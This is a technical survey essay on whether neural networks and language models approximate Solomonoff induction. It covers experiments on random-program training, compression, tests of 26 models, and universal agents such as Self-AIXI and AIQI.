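1. Choose a function in a working program, and tell a larger model that there is a bug somewhere downstream of it, even if there isn't.
2. Let the larger model look for the bug. It usually finds something to improve, such as a missing check or an inaccurate comment.
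3. Turn the change into a bug report, and ask the model to solve the problem again using only the report.
4. Compare the two sets of changes, and use the attempts for training if they overlap enough.

With 51 types of bug and 1,000 functions, this can produce 51,000 examples from one program. Dettmers reports that generating 7,000 examples took the equivalent of 19 days on one GPU. A model with 32 billion weights trained on these examples matched the larger model on that software, and with more data it did better. This is good evidence that artificial data can transfer skills to a smaller model and adapt it to unfamiliar code, but it doesn't show that the best models can gain new skills from data they generate themselves.

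Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that a model trained on human writing can't go beyond human concepts. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only from before Newton, and think it very unlikely that this model would work out general relativity. But no single person of that period could have done so either, because physicists needed centuries of experiments and new mathematics. The example therefore supports the idea that machines will need to do experiments more than the idea that neural networks can't form new concepts.

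### The brain as evidence

The brain runs on 20 watts, so physics allows general intelligence at very low power. In the online discussion of *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a critic argued that training even an extremely intelligent person takes at most 3 megawatt-hours of energy, about what a brain uses in 17 years. Colossus 2 can use that much in 11 seconds. The comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's design.

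Dettmers argues that energy limits human intelligence too, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support two larger brains. If he is right, this limit applies to bodies but not to data centres, which don't get their energy from food. Colossus 2 has as much power as 47 million brains use.

Estimates of how many operations a computer would need to do the brain's work range from about $10^{15}$ to $10^{21}$ a second. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* considers using the total computation a brain performs while growing up to estimate how much is needed to train a machine. By this measure, engineers may already have far more computation than they need or far too little. Over 20 years, the low figure gives about $6\times10^{23}$ operations, roughly 1/800 of the largest training run estimated by September 2025, and the high figure gives about $6\times10^{29}$, over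 1,000 times as many as in that run.

Jacob Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that the brain's abilities come from a general learning method. He thinks evolution supplied this method along with a rough layout, a reward system and a few simple circuits, and that people learn nearly everything else. His argument resembles Sutton's. He concludes that simple networks with general learning methods may be the only workable route to general intelligence. He regards AIXI as a formal version of the same idea, but calls it "dumb as a rock in any practical sense".

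Cannell's case rests partly on the limited amount of information that genes can carry. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 connections for every bit. Genes can therefore specify how to build a type of circuit and repeat it, but not every connection.

His best experimental evidence is a study published in 2000, in which researchers redirected nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed the kinds of feature detectors found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as normal. Some blind people find their way by listening to the echoes of clicks, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in regions that normally handle vision.

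Critics replied that evolution has specialised the brain much more than this suggests. The same functions appear in the same places in different people and even different species. Damage to one region can leave someone permanently unable to recognise faces, although one might expect a universal learner to move the task elsewhere. Many animals can also walk almost immediately after birth. Cannell answered that a region near the nerves from the eyes will naturally learn to see, and that damage to hardware also destroys whatever that hardware has learned.

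The ferret experiment is strong evidence that the cortex can learn different tasks, but it doesn't show that the brain's starting design is simple. Even if the learning method is general, engineers might also need to copy the arrangement of regions and rewards, which might be difficult.

People also learn language from far fewer words than networks do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words every day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. GPT-3 learned from about a thousand times as many, and Chinchilla from nearly 5,000 times as many, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

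One explanation is that people also learn through their senses. An eye sends the brain something like 10 million bits a second, so in about six weeks of waking life it delivers more bits than Chinchilla's entire training text. But sight can't be the main explanation, because people born blind learn to speak and reason without it.

Evolution probably accounts for some of the difference. The genome is too small to store much knowledge of the world, but it could easily contain a good learning method, which would reduce the data a child needs, much as a well-chosen prior does for Solomonoff induction. Children also choose what to pay attention to and can ask questions, while a network in training receives whatever text comes next. A network that learned language as efficiently as a person would need about a millionth of the 300 trillion tokens in the public stock of text, but nobody yet knows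 how to train one.

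## Whether trained networks approximate Solomonoff induction

A well-chosen prior reduces the data a learner needs, and training a network on a wide range of data may be one way to give it such a prior. Some researchers go further and argue that a network trained to minimise log loss comes to approximate Solomonoff induction, although nobody programs it to list hypotheses or to prefer short ones. Their argument starts from a short, undisputed piece of mathematics, but people disagree about how closely real networks and training data match its assumptions.

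### Why minimising log loss produces a mixture

Suppose half of a network's training sequences come from a task that produces only ones, and the other half from a fair coin. The network receives the symbols but not which task produced them. Out of 160 sequences, about 80 come from each task. All 80 sequences of ones begin with 111, and so do about 10 of the coin's. In about 85 of these 90 sequences, the next symbol is a 1. Log loss is lowest when predictions match frequencies, so the best probability to assign to a 1 after 111 is 85/90, or 0.944.

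Someone who knew both tasks could get the same number by weighting them as Solomonoff induction weights programs. Each task starts with a weight of 1/2. After 111, the first task's weight is still 1/2 and the coin's is 1/16, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the probability of another 1 is $(8+0.5)/9$, or 0.944. A network that only matches frequencies therefore ends up making Bayesian predictions.

The same holds for any collection of tasks. Let $w_\nu$ be the share of training sequences that come from task $\nu$, and let $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ be the mixture of all the tasks. The average log loss of a predictor $\rho$ is then

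$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\bigl[-\log_2\rho(x)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\bigl[-\log_2\rho(x)\bigr]=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The first step holds because picking a task and then a sequence from it is the same as drawing a sequence from the mixture. In the second, $H(\xi)$ is the entropy of the mixture, which is the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor. The term $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if $\rho$ and $\xi$ give the same probabilities. The mixture is therefore the predictor with the lowest possible loss. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind set out this argument for neural networks in 2019.

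After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but its predictions still adapt to each new sequence, as they did after 111. This is called amortised prediction because training does the computationally intensive inference once, and adapting to new data then takes little computation.

If the tasks are programs for the reference machine, and an $n$-bit program has a weight of about $2^{-n}$, the mixture is Solomonoff's predictor and has its error bound. Drawing tasks with these weights is easy, because the outputs of programs chosen by coin tosses follow the universal prior. Solomonoff's probabilities can't be computed, but running these random programs produces samples from them, except when a program runs forever without printing its next symbol.

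### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hutter and Veness, were the first to train networks on such samples, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They made the sampling finite by limiting the programs' length, running time and output length. They proved that the sampled frequencies converge on Solomonoff's prior as all three limits and the number of samples grow. A network trained on the samples would also converge on the prior if it could represent it and training could find that representation, but they call both assumptions unrealistic.

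Their programs used a language with seven instructions, which move left or right along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, begin or end a loop, and print. Each program ran for 1,000 steps on 200 cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

They trained five kinds of network: transformers, plain recurrent networks, two recurrent designs with extra memory, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running summary. They trained each kind in three sizes, and each size from three random starting points. The largest transformer had six layers and, assuming the usual proportions, roughly 5 million weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences in total.

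Besides random programs, they used two other sources of data for comparison, and trained separate networks on each.

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random suffix trees | Context-tree weighting, which is the exact mixture | The largest transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close |
| 15 tasks such as binary addition, sorting and reversing a string | The correct answers | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
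| Random programs | An upper limit on Solomonoff's log loss | All the networks beat the limit, and larger ones generally did better |

The suffix trees provide the clearest evidence because the best possible predictor is known to be the method MC-AIXI-CTW uses to average over all trees. The largest transformer had never received a description of a tree, yet its predictions on a sample sequence almost exactly matched the optimal ones, as the identity implies.

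The result for random programs is harder to interpret. Solomonoff's log loss on a sequence can't exceed the length of any program that prints it. To calculate an upper bound, Grau-Moya and colleagues removed the useless instructions from the program that generated each sequence and counted $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, for each remaining instruction. A program of 20 instructions gives a bound of about 56 bits. The networks' losses were below the bound, even though the networks never had access to the programs. But many programs can print the same sequence, so Solomonoff's true loss may also be far below the bound, and the experiment can't show how close the networks came to that loss.

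The data were also monotonous. Only about one random program in 5,000 printed anything irregular, so if every training sequence was new, about 13,000 of the 64 million were irregular. The researchers later raised the share from 0.02% to 2.5% by changing how they chose instructions, but they reported their results before training any network on the improved data. They also proved that choosing instructions this way preserves universality. Programs may come from any computable distribution that gives every finite program a nonzero probability, provided that a program's probability approaches zero as its length increases. The result is always the universal prior of some other reference machine.

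Some of what the networks learned carried over to new problems. Transformers trained only on random programs were slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, and LSTMs trained on those programs did best on the suffix trees.

The clearest failure was on sequences longer than the training sequences, which had 256 symbols. When the researchers tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, and their errors were often ten times those of the other designs. LSTMs performed best on these longer sequences. Solomonoff's bound covers sequences of any length, so these transformers approximated his predictor, at best, only up to the length they were trained on.

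A transformer's fixed number of layers is a further obstacle. Following a program for 1,000 steps would naively take 1,000 layers, and the largest transformer tested had six. Other researchers have shown that a transformer can take shortcuts when following a machine with finite memory, so that $T$ steps need a number of layers that grows only as $\log T$, which is about 10 for 1,000 steps. But many programs are unlikely to have such shortcuts.

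Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues returned to the subject in *Algorithmic compression via pretrained neural networks* (2026). As Li and Teng describe the paper, it treats log-loss training as learning to compress data by approximating the Bayesian mixture of the processes that generated the data. It also identifies the theory's main gap as what happens when a network can't represent the mixture or training doesn't reach the minimum loss.

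### From random programs to human text

Language models are trained on human writing rather than on the output of random programs. The identity still applies, but the mixture is now over the processes that produced the text, each weighted by how often it occurs. A perfect language model would predict like a Bayesian whose prior is given by those weights. It would resemble Solomonoff induction only to the extent that patterns become rarer in the text as the programs that generate them get longer.

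There is some reason to expect human text to resemble samples from Solomonoff's prior, which favours strings with short descriptions, since counting, repetition and simple grammar are common and elaborate patterns are individually rare. But people write about what interests them. The text of a famous play appears in thousands of copies despite its long description, and the output of most short programs appears in no one's writing. Grau-Moya and colleagues regard this focus on human interests as an advantage, because it makes the text match the tasks people want done. They suggest training on a mixture of text and program output.

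Solomonoff induction's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor, including a trained network, by at most a fixed number of bits. A network has no such guarantee relative to Solomonoff induction, even if it scores perfectly on text. For example, a program of a few thousand bits can print the digits of $\pi$ from the billionth onwards, so Solomonoff induction would make at most a few thousand mistakes in predicting them. A network that can't carry out the calculation between one token and the next can do little better than give each digit a probability of 1/10, which loses 3.3 bits on every digit.

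### Simple functions and compressed pictures

Networks may have a bias toward simplicity that doesn't come from their data. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis (2018) looked for this bias in a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ functions it could compute. They set the weights at random ten billion times and recorded which function resulted. Some functions came up many times, and the frequent ones were simple. If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice, and the chance on any one trial of getting a function with a description shorter than 100 bits would be under 1 in 268 million.

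Chris Mingard and colleagues (2023) found that when they weakened this bias by starting training from larger random weights, the networks became worse at learning simple functions. This helps explain why a network with far more weights than training examples doesn't just memorise the examples. However, this bias affects which function training arrives at, while the claim about Solomonoff induction concerns how the trained network weighs hypotheses as it processes a new sequence. A bias towards simple functions in training makes it easier for a network to learn to favour simple hypotheses when processing a sequence, but isn't enough to produce that behaviour.

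The best-known evidence about trained language models comes from compression. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind used Chinchilla's predictions to compress small patches of greyscale photographs and short clips of recorded speech, both encoded as text characters. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, which is designed for images, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

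These percentages exclude the size of the model. At 16 bits each, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, while each collection of test data was only one gigabyte, so the model is impractical as a compressor. The result is more impressive as evidence of adaptation, because the model had to learn the statistics of pixels from the patch it was compressing. This ability may require a large model. In 2024 David Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues, some of them from the same group, trained much smaller transformers directly on text, images and sound. These could beat the standard formats even when the size of the weights was included, but they transferred poorly to kinds of data missing from their training.

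*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that good compression is weak evidence of Solomonoff induction. A zip program compresses text by finding repeated strings, without modelling what generated them, and a predictor can likewise do well on photographs by learning that neighbouring pixels are alike. The same objection applies to the experiment on random weights, which measured simplicity with a method related to zip compression.

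A predictor can be much better at coding the next symbol without having found the rule, as their own small experiment illustrates. They showed several predictors the first 16 bits of sequences from 48 simple rules. Context-tree weighting had a far lower log loss on the next bit than a small transformer, 0.81 against 6.89. But it guessed only 53.8% of the following 64 bits correctly and the transformer 54.4%, both close to chance.

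### What a small average error can hide

In October 2026, Li and Teng studied the gap that Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues had identified. They asked how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds when a network's log loss is slightly above the minimum. They call this excess $\eta$ and measure it in total bits over a whole sequence, not per symbol. In the identity, $\eta$ is an upper bound on $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$.

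If a tester draws tasks with the same frequencies as in training, the network's total squared error, averaged over tasks, exceeds the exact mixture's by at most $\eta\ln 2$, or about 0.0007 when $\eta=0.001$.

Single tasks can fare much worse. Suppose a task has a weight of $2^{-20}$, so that it supplies about one training sequence in a million. The exact mixture's total squared error on it is at most $20\ln 2$, or about 14. For the network, Li and Teng prove a limit of

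$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right),$$

where $w$ is the task's weight. The factor in front is about 1.1, and the bracket contains 20 plus 1,049, so the limit is about 1,170. A second theorem in the same paper lowers it to 941.

| Share of training sequences | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for a network with $\eta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 in about a million | 14 | 1,170 |
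| 1 in about a billion | 21 | 1.2 million |

Training minimises the average loss over the data. If a task makes up a millionth of the data, 1,000 extra bits of loss on it add only 0.001 bits to that average.

To prove that errors of this size can really occur, Li and Teng damage a perfect predictor in a place where the average hardly registers it:

1. Choose a task that always prints the same sequence, and an opening stretch of it that is rare everywhere else. Call the mixture's probability for this opening $q$.
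2. Replace the next $N$ predictions after the opening with fifty-fifty guesses, and leave every other prediction alone.
3. Each altered prediction costs at most 1 bit and comes into play in at most a fraction $q$ of sequences, so the average loss rises by at most $qN$.
4. Make $N$ as large as the allowance permits, which is $\eta/q$ rounded down.

If the opening occurs in no other task, $q$ is $2^{-20}$ and $N$ is 1,048. In the chosen task, the opening occurs every time. Each fifty-fifty guess has a squared error of 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the two symbols, so the total is 524. The limit of 941 is therefore less than twice the total error a predictor can have.

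Li and Teng prove that the universal prior contains infinitely many tasks vulnerable to this kind of damage. In their examples, each sequence consists of the length of a random string, the string itself, and then endless zeros. After a few dozen zeros, a person would expect another, but the damaged predictor could keep treating the next digit as a coin toss for a thousand zeros or more.

The construction is artificial, and it doesn't show that gradient descent arranges a network's errors this way. Li and Teng point to a related effect in practice. When engineers train a small network to imitate a large one, the small network can keep its average performance while getting worse on rare categories. The proofs need independent checking because AI tools drafted all of them, though Li and Teng say they checked and revised the results. The proof of the main lower bound has only the four steps above,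 which are easy to verify.

Their results also suggest a remedy, which is to train on more examples of the rare task. If engineers raise its share of the training data from a millionth to 1%, and the network still comes within 0.001 bits of the new minimum, the limit on its error falls from 941 to about 6. For a family of related tasks, the relevant weight is the family's total share, so no single task has to be common. This gives a mathematical reason for adding examples of important but rare subjects. But it only helps with tasks that somebody thought to include, whereas Solomonoff's guarantee was attractive because it didn't require anyone to list the tasks in advance.

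Training could instead minimise the average of the squared log loss over whole sequences, which penalises rare disasters more heavily. The limit for a single task then contains the square root of $\eta/w$ instead of $\eta/w$, where $\eta$ now measures the excess in the squared loss, but it also gains a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence.

The choice of reference machine also matters more for an approximate predictor. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, switching machines adds only about $c$ bits to the loss of exact Solomonoff induction. For a network trained on one machine's programs and tested on the other's, Li and Teng's limit multiplies $\eta$ by $4^c$, which is about a trillion for a difference of 20 bits. This quantifies the problem behind Neth's dilemma, since the theorem showing that the choice of machine is harmless in the long run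 guarantees very little for an approximation.

All these limits assume that $\eta$ is known for the whole population of sequences, but engineers only see a sample. Li and Teng extend the average result to finite data, and the extra error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest sequence. For 20 tosses of a fair coin, the formula gives no useful limit until the sample contains trillions of sequences. Real networks need less data because they generalise, which this part of the theory doesn't capture. None of the results cover a predictor that guides actions, where errors can grow further.

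### The argument over language models

Wan and Mei make a bolder claim than Grau-Moya and colleagues, arguing that ordinary language-model training approximates Solomonoff's prior without any special data. Their proof turns a language model into a family of programs. Each program contains a compressed copy of a text $x$, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed with which the model continues the text. The model is part of the reference machine, so its weights don't add to the programs' length.

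The sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over all these programs, where $\ell$ is a program's length, is $\overline M(x)$. They are only some of the programs in Solomonoff's sum, so $\overline M(x)\le M(x)$. A model with a lower log loss compresses the text into fewer bits, which shortens the programs and raises $\overline M(x)$ towards $M(x)$. Wan and Mei also find that, for a long text, $\overline M$ gives each possible next token about a quarter of the probability the model gives it. This factor is the same for every token, so rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes it. They conclude that predicting the next token is approximate Solomonoff induction.

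The inequality is correct, but $\overline M$ can rise towards $M$ and still remain far below it. For a million digits of $\pi$ from the billionth onwards, a model that gives each digit a probability of 1/10 needs about 3.3 million bits to encode them, while the shortest program needs a few thousand. $\overline M$ is then a tiny fraction of $M$. The construction would also work with the compressor behind zip files, and improving that compressor would raise $\overline M$ in the same way. Building the model into the reference machine is a further weakness, because such a machine would fail Rathmanner and Hutter's test for natural machines.

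Zenil and colleagues make the first of these objections. They report that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that $\overline M$ is close to $M$, which is most of what the proof needed to show.

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock propose the more modest hypothesis that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing sequence prediction method. This could be true even if the approximation is poor. They discuss evidence for and against the hypothesis.

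Zenil and colleagues start from the standard result that log loss is lowest when the predictor reproduces the distribution that produced its training data. That objective does not list programs or give them weights of $2^{-n}$. If engineers filter the data or repeat some of it, the best predictor changes, so the choice of data partly determines its predictions. With the same data and the same kind of network, more computation only brings the predictor closer to the same target. On this view, the bias toward short programs in the networks trained on random programs comes from the program generator.

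The argument is sound, and it leaves less disagreement than the paper's title suggests. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network might learn a procedure like Solomonoff's, and deny only that log loss alone guarantees it. But training also involves a huge and varied collection of text and a network with some preference for simple functions. Either might supply what log loss lacks, though it would take measurements to find out.

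### Tests on 26 language models

Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of openly available language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights. They gave the models sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2 and recorded the models' probabilities for the next digit. For comparison, they defined a set of 177,591 simple programs, each of which prints one digit forever, repeats a block of up to five digits, or calculates each digit from the previous one or two. The shortest program takes 3.58 bits to describe and the longest 20.43. The set is small enough to calculate the exact mixture.

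Their main test uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, a simple predictor that looks only at how often each digit has appeared so far. A mixture that gives KT a weight of one tenth cannot fall more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, behind KT on any sequence. A mixture they built this way fell 3.316 bits behind in the worst case. All 26 models exceeded the limit on their worst sequence of 24 digits. The best was 4.5 bits behind KT, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

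On sequences of up to 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, while three others kept falling further behind. A mixture that gave KT a weight between $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-13}$ would behave like the first three.

The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the weight of one tenth that the researchers chose for KT. In Solomonoff induction, KT's weight depends on the length of its program on the reference machine. If that program takes 50 bits, Solomonoff's predictor could fall up to about 50 bits behind KT, further than the median model did. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model might satisfy a looser limit. The three models that kept falling further behind are stronger evidence, but 256 digits are too few to show that the gap would never level off.

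A second test checked whether a model's predictions could be any mixture of the 177,591 programs. In 80 of 91 cases they could not be, and in the other 11 the measurements were too noisy to tell. This is little evidence about whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction, whose mixture contains infinitely many other programs and so would fail the test too. The researchers note that any model not confined to their set must fail.

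The third test measured whether the models predicted sequences from short programs better than sequences from long ones, on a scale where 0 matches the exact mixture and 1 matches KT. In the Qwen family, the score improved from 1.42 at 0.8 billion weights to 0.08 at 27 billion. In the Gemma family, it worsened from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. Putting a space after each digit changed one Gemma model's score from 2.47 to −1.74. Because the score is so sensitive to spacing, it is weak evidence of how a model weighs hypotheses, and the researchers conclude that they found no effect of scale in either direction. Further training to follow instructions or to reason hardly changed the score in the two families where they could check.

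The format of the test probably worsened the models' results. They received bare digits with no explanation, and some assigned probability to continuations other than the three digits. The researchers discarded this probability, which for one model was up to 83% of the total, and rescaled the rest. Strings like these are also very rare in human writing, and Li and Teng's limits allow large errors on rare tasks even in a network that is nearly perfect on average. Poor results here are therefore compatible with a good approximation to the mixture of human text.

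In the small experiment with 48 rules, programs that searched a list of 11,250 candidate rules predicted later bits much better than the transformer, which had learned only from the 16 bits it was given. The comparison favoured the search programs because their list contained the correct rule. Weighting the candidates by program length gave 65.4% accuracy, and weighting them equally gave 74.8%. The result supports searching for explicit rules but does not support Solomonoff's particular weights. The search methods that Zenil and colleagues recommend for larger problems come largely from Zenil's earlier research.

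None of the 26 models was a frontier system. The largest had a fifth as many weights as GPT-3, and the tests allowed no written reasoning. Zenil and colleagues assert that two frontier systems, which they call Fable and Astra, combine neural networks with symbolic methods and so are no longer purely statistical, but they tested neither. They also propose a better experiment, comparing sequences that look equally irregular to an ordinary compressor but come from programs of very different lengths. For example, it could compare the output of a short random-number program with the throws of a real die. A predictor like Solomonoff's would eventually learn to predict the program's output, but it could never learn to predict the die.

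## From a trained predictor to an agent

A network trained on human text can already produce actions, because the text includes commands, chess moves and decisions. Sampling from its predictions gives roughly what a person would have written next, so a perfect predictor of chess records would often follow a beginner's opening with a beginner's mistakes. AIXI adds exhaustive planning to its predictor and takes the action with the highest expected reward, regardless of what a person would do. Exhaustive planning requires too much computation for scaled systems, so they use reinforcement learning, written reasoning, search, tools and memory instead.

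### What scaled systems add to prediction

In a simple version of reinforcement learning, a model might make eight attempts at a problem and succeed twice, for an average score of 0.25. Training then makes each success more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which it beat the average, and each failure less likely, in proportion to the 0.25 by which it fell short. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no worked solutions to imitate at that stage.

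Many laboratories also penalise the model for moving too far from the original predictor. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues showed in 2022 that the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of the answer $y$, $R(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the trained predictor as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. Suppose the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The weight of the correct answers then grows 148-fold, and the success rate rises to 60%. AIXI starts with a prior over environments, whereas this is a prior over actions, learned from people.

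Written reasoning and search over many candidate answers partly substitute for planning. Tools replace some predictions with facts, since a model that can run a program doesn't have to predict the output. Memory carries information from one step to the next.

### One cycle of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, repeats the cycle in the table until the model stops.

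| Step | Coding agent | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the history | The harness supplies the request, recent commands and results, and some notes | Uses the complete history |
| Update beliefs | The network's fixed weights process this text | Discards every program that doesn't fit |
| Plan | The model writes out a few options | Evaluates every course of action up to the horizon |
| Act | The harness runs the command that the model writes | Takes the action with the highest expected total reward |
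| Receive the result | The computer returns output, usually without a reward | Receives an observation and a reward |

Both procedures alternate between actions and observations and base their predictions on the past. They differ most in how they use reward. AIXI plans for future rewards, while the coding agent mostly relies on habits that earned rewards during training. The agent runs the failing test first because doing so tended to precede success, whereas AIXI would run it only after calculating that the information was worth the time.

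Meulemans and colleagues criticise this arrangement because it uses the trained predictor only as a starting point for the policy. Reinforcement learning then strengthens what worked in the past, without using the predictor's ability to forecast what will happen next. They focus mainly on settings where other agents are also learning, which makes past success a poor guide. Written reasoning restores some forecasting, as when a model writes that deleting a file would break the program and chooses another command. But the forecasts cover only the options the model writes down, and they may contradict one another.

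### Self-AIXI

Planning is wasteful because an agent that searches thousands of futures before each action discards most of that work and starts again in the next cycle. AlphaZero saves some of it by training a network to predict the moves that its search will choose. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, took this idea to its limit. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies, which are hypotheses about its own behaviour. In each cycle it takes the action

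$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q_\nu^\pi(h,a),$$

where $h$ is the history, $\omega$ and $w$ are the current weights of the policies $\pi$ and environments $\nu$, and $Q_\nu^\pi(h,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in environment $\nu$ and then following policy $\pi$. There is only one max, where AIXI's equation has one for every remaining cycle. Self-AIXI chooses the best action now and assumes that it will later act as it predicts.

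Suppose Self-AIXI plays a two-cycle game many times, always starting at the bottom of a slide. Resting earns 1 per cycle. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next cycle the agent can either slide down and earn 4 or stay at the top and earn nothing. If it predicts a 30% chance that it will slide once it is at the top, climbing is worth only 1.2 and resting twice is worth 2, so it rests. If it ever reached the top, it would slide, because 4 is more than 0, and its prediction of its own behaviour would improve. Once it gave sliding a probability above one half, it would start to climb.

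However, it never collects that evidence unless it has some reason to climb. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's if its behaviour is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that actions it doesn't take can't lead to situations where its predicted behaviour is much worse. They conjectured that this assumption holds except in exotic cases. Kim and Lee removed the assumption by making the agent act at random with a small fixed probability. In the slide game, it would then sometimes climb by accident and discover that it slides. Because it never stops making random moves, its performance only comes close to the optimum.

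The proof also requires Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself to include its actual behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that Catt and colleagues never constructed a set of policies with this property, and supplies theorems that use a reflective oracle. It also suggests that Self-AIXI may describe how people plan, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will eventually follow.

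In small tests with context-tree weighting as the predictor, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI on three problems and matched it on two.

### AIQI

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. Apart from occasional random moves, it takes the action for which it predicts the highest total discounted reward.

A total over the next 100 cycles isn't known until 100 cycles later, so the agent can't add it to the history after each action. Kim and Lee solve this with many predictors that take turns. If there are 200 of them, each one predicts a total every 200 cycles, and by then its previous target is known.

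AIQI provably comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable performance, eventually, in every environment it covers. AIXI can't guarantee this because it never acts at random. The conditions are demanding. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent discounts rewards by 5% per cycle and the margin is 0.1. The theorem then requires a horizon of 149 cycles, 226 predictors, reward totals rounded to one of 2,000 levels and a random choice of action at most once in 2,000 cycles. With two possible actions, the proof's argument applies only once the predictors' remaining error is below about $10^{-281}$. AIQI may do well long before that, but the theorem doesn't bound how long it will take.

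AIQI also needs its hypotheses to include a correct predictor of its own future rewards. This requirement is circular, as it is for Self-AIXI, because those rewards depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee also use a reflective oracle to address it.

AIQI's guarantee fails when AIQI learns from another player's behaviour. In a simplified version of Kim and Lee's counterexample, a game has several moves. Playing A every time earns 1, starting with A and then deviating earns 0, and starting with anything else earns 0.3. The previous player often started with A but completed the sequence in only 15% of those games. AIQI learns from them that starting with A is worth 0.15, so it starts with something else and earns 0.3. An agent with a correct model of the game would predict that it could earn 1 by playing A every time.

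In Kim and Lee's tests, AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time on all three problems, because it doesn't plan. But the comparison put MC-AIXI-CTW at a disadvantage, since it simulated only 40 futures per decision on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation.

AIQI resembles DQN, and Self-AIXI resembles AlphaZero. Reinforcement learning on a language model's own attempts also partly resembles Self-AIXI, because the model repeatedly learns to reproduce slightly better versions of its own behaviour. The proofs show that an agent can give up long-range planning, or even a model of the world, and still behave near-optimally in the limit. But they assume exact Bayesian inference over enormous sets of hypotheses and an agent that learns forever, so they don't show that present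 training achieves this. AIQI's failure has more practical relevance, because records of other people's actions show only how well those actions worked for them. This is a reason to let a system practise for itself.

### How planning finds a predictor's mistakes

Practice also matters because an agent's choices determine which of its predictions it relies on. Suwandi gives an example that can be followed with small numbers.

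An agent makes ten choices between left and right, then receives a reward of 1 or 0. Every sequence earns the reward half the time, except ten lefts in a row, which earns it a quarter of the time. The trained predictor gives the correct probability of reward for the other 1,023 sequences, but it predicts a probability of three quarters for ten lefts. Its training data came from random choices, so ten lefts turned up about once in 1,024 attempts.

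| | Random choices | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent goes left ten times | 1 in 1,024 | always |
| Average extra log loss per attempt | 0.0008 bits | 0.79 bits |
| Predicted average reward | 0.5002 | 0.75 |
| Actual average reward | 0.4998 | 0.25 |

The predictor looks almost perfect on the training data. But when the planner compares all 1,024 sequences of ten choices, it picks the one whose reward the predictor overestimates, and earns half of what any other sequence would have earned. With 20 choices instead of ten, the average extra loss in training falls below a millionth of a bit, but the planner loses just as much reward. Suwandi's bound on the error in a plan's predicted value is 0.52 here, close to the actual error of 0.50.

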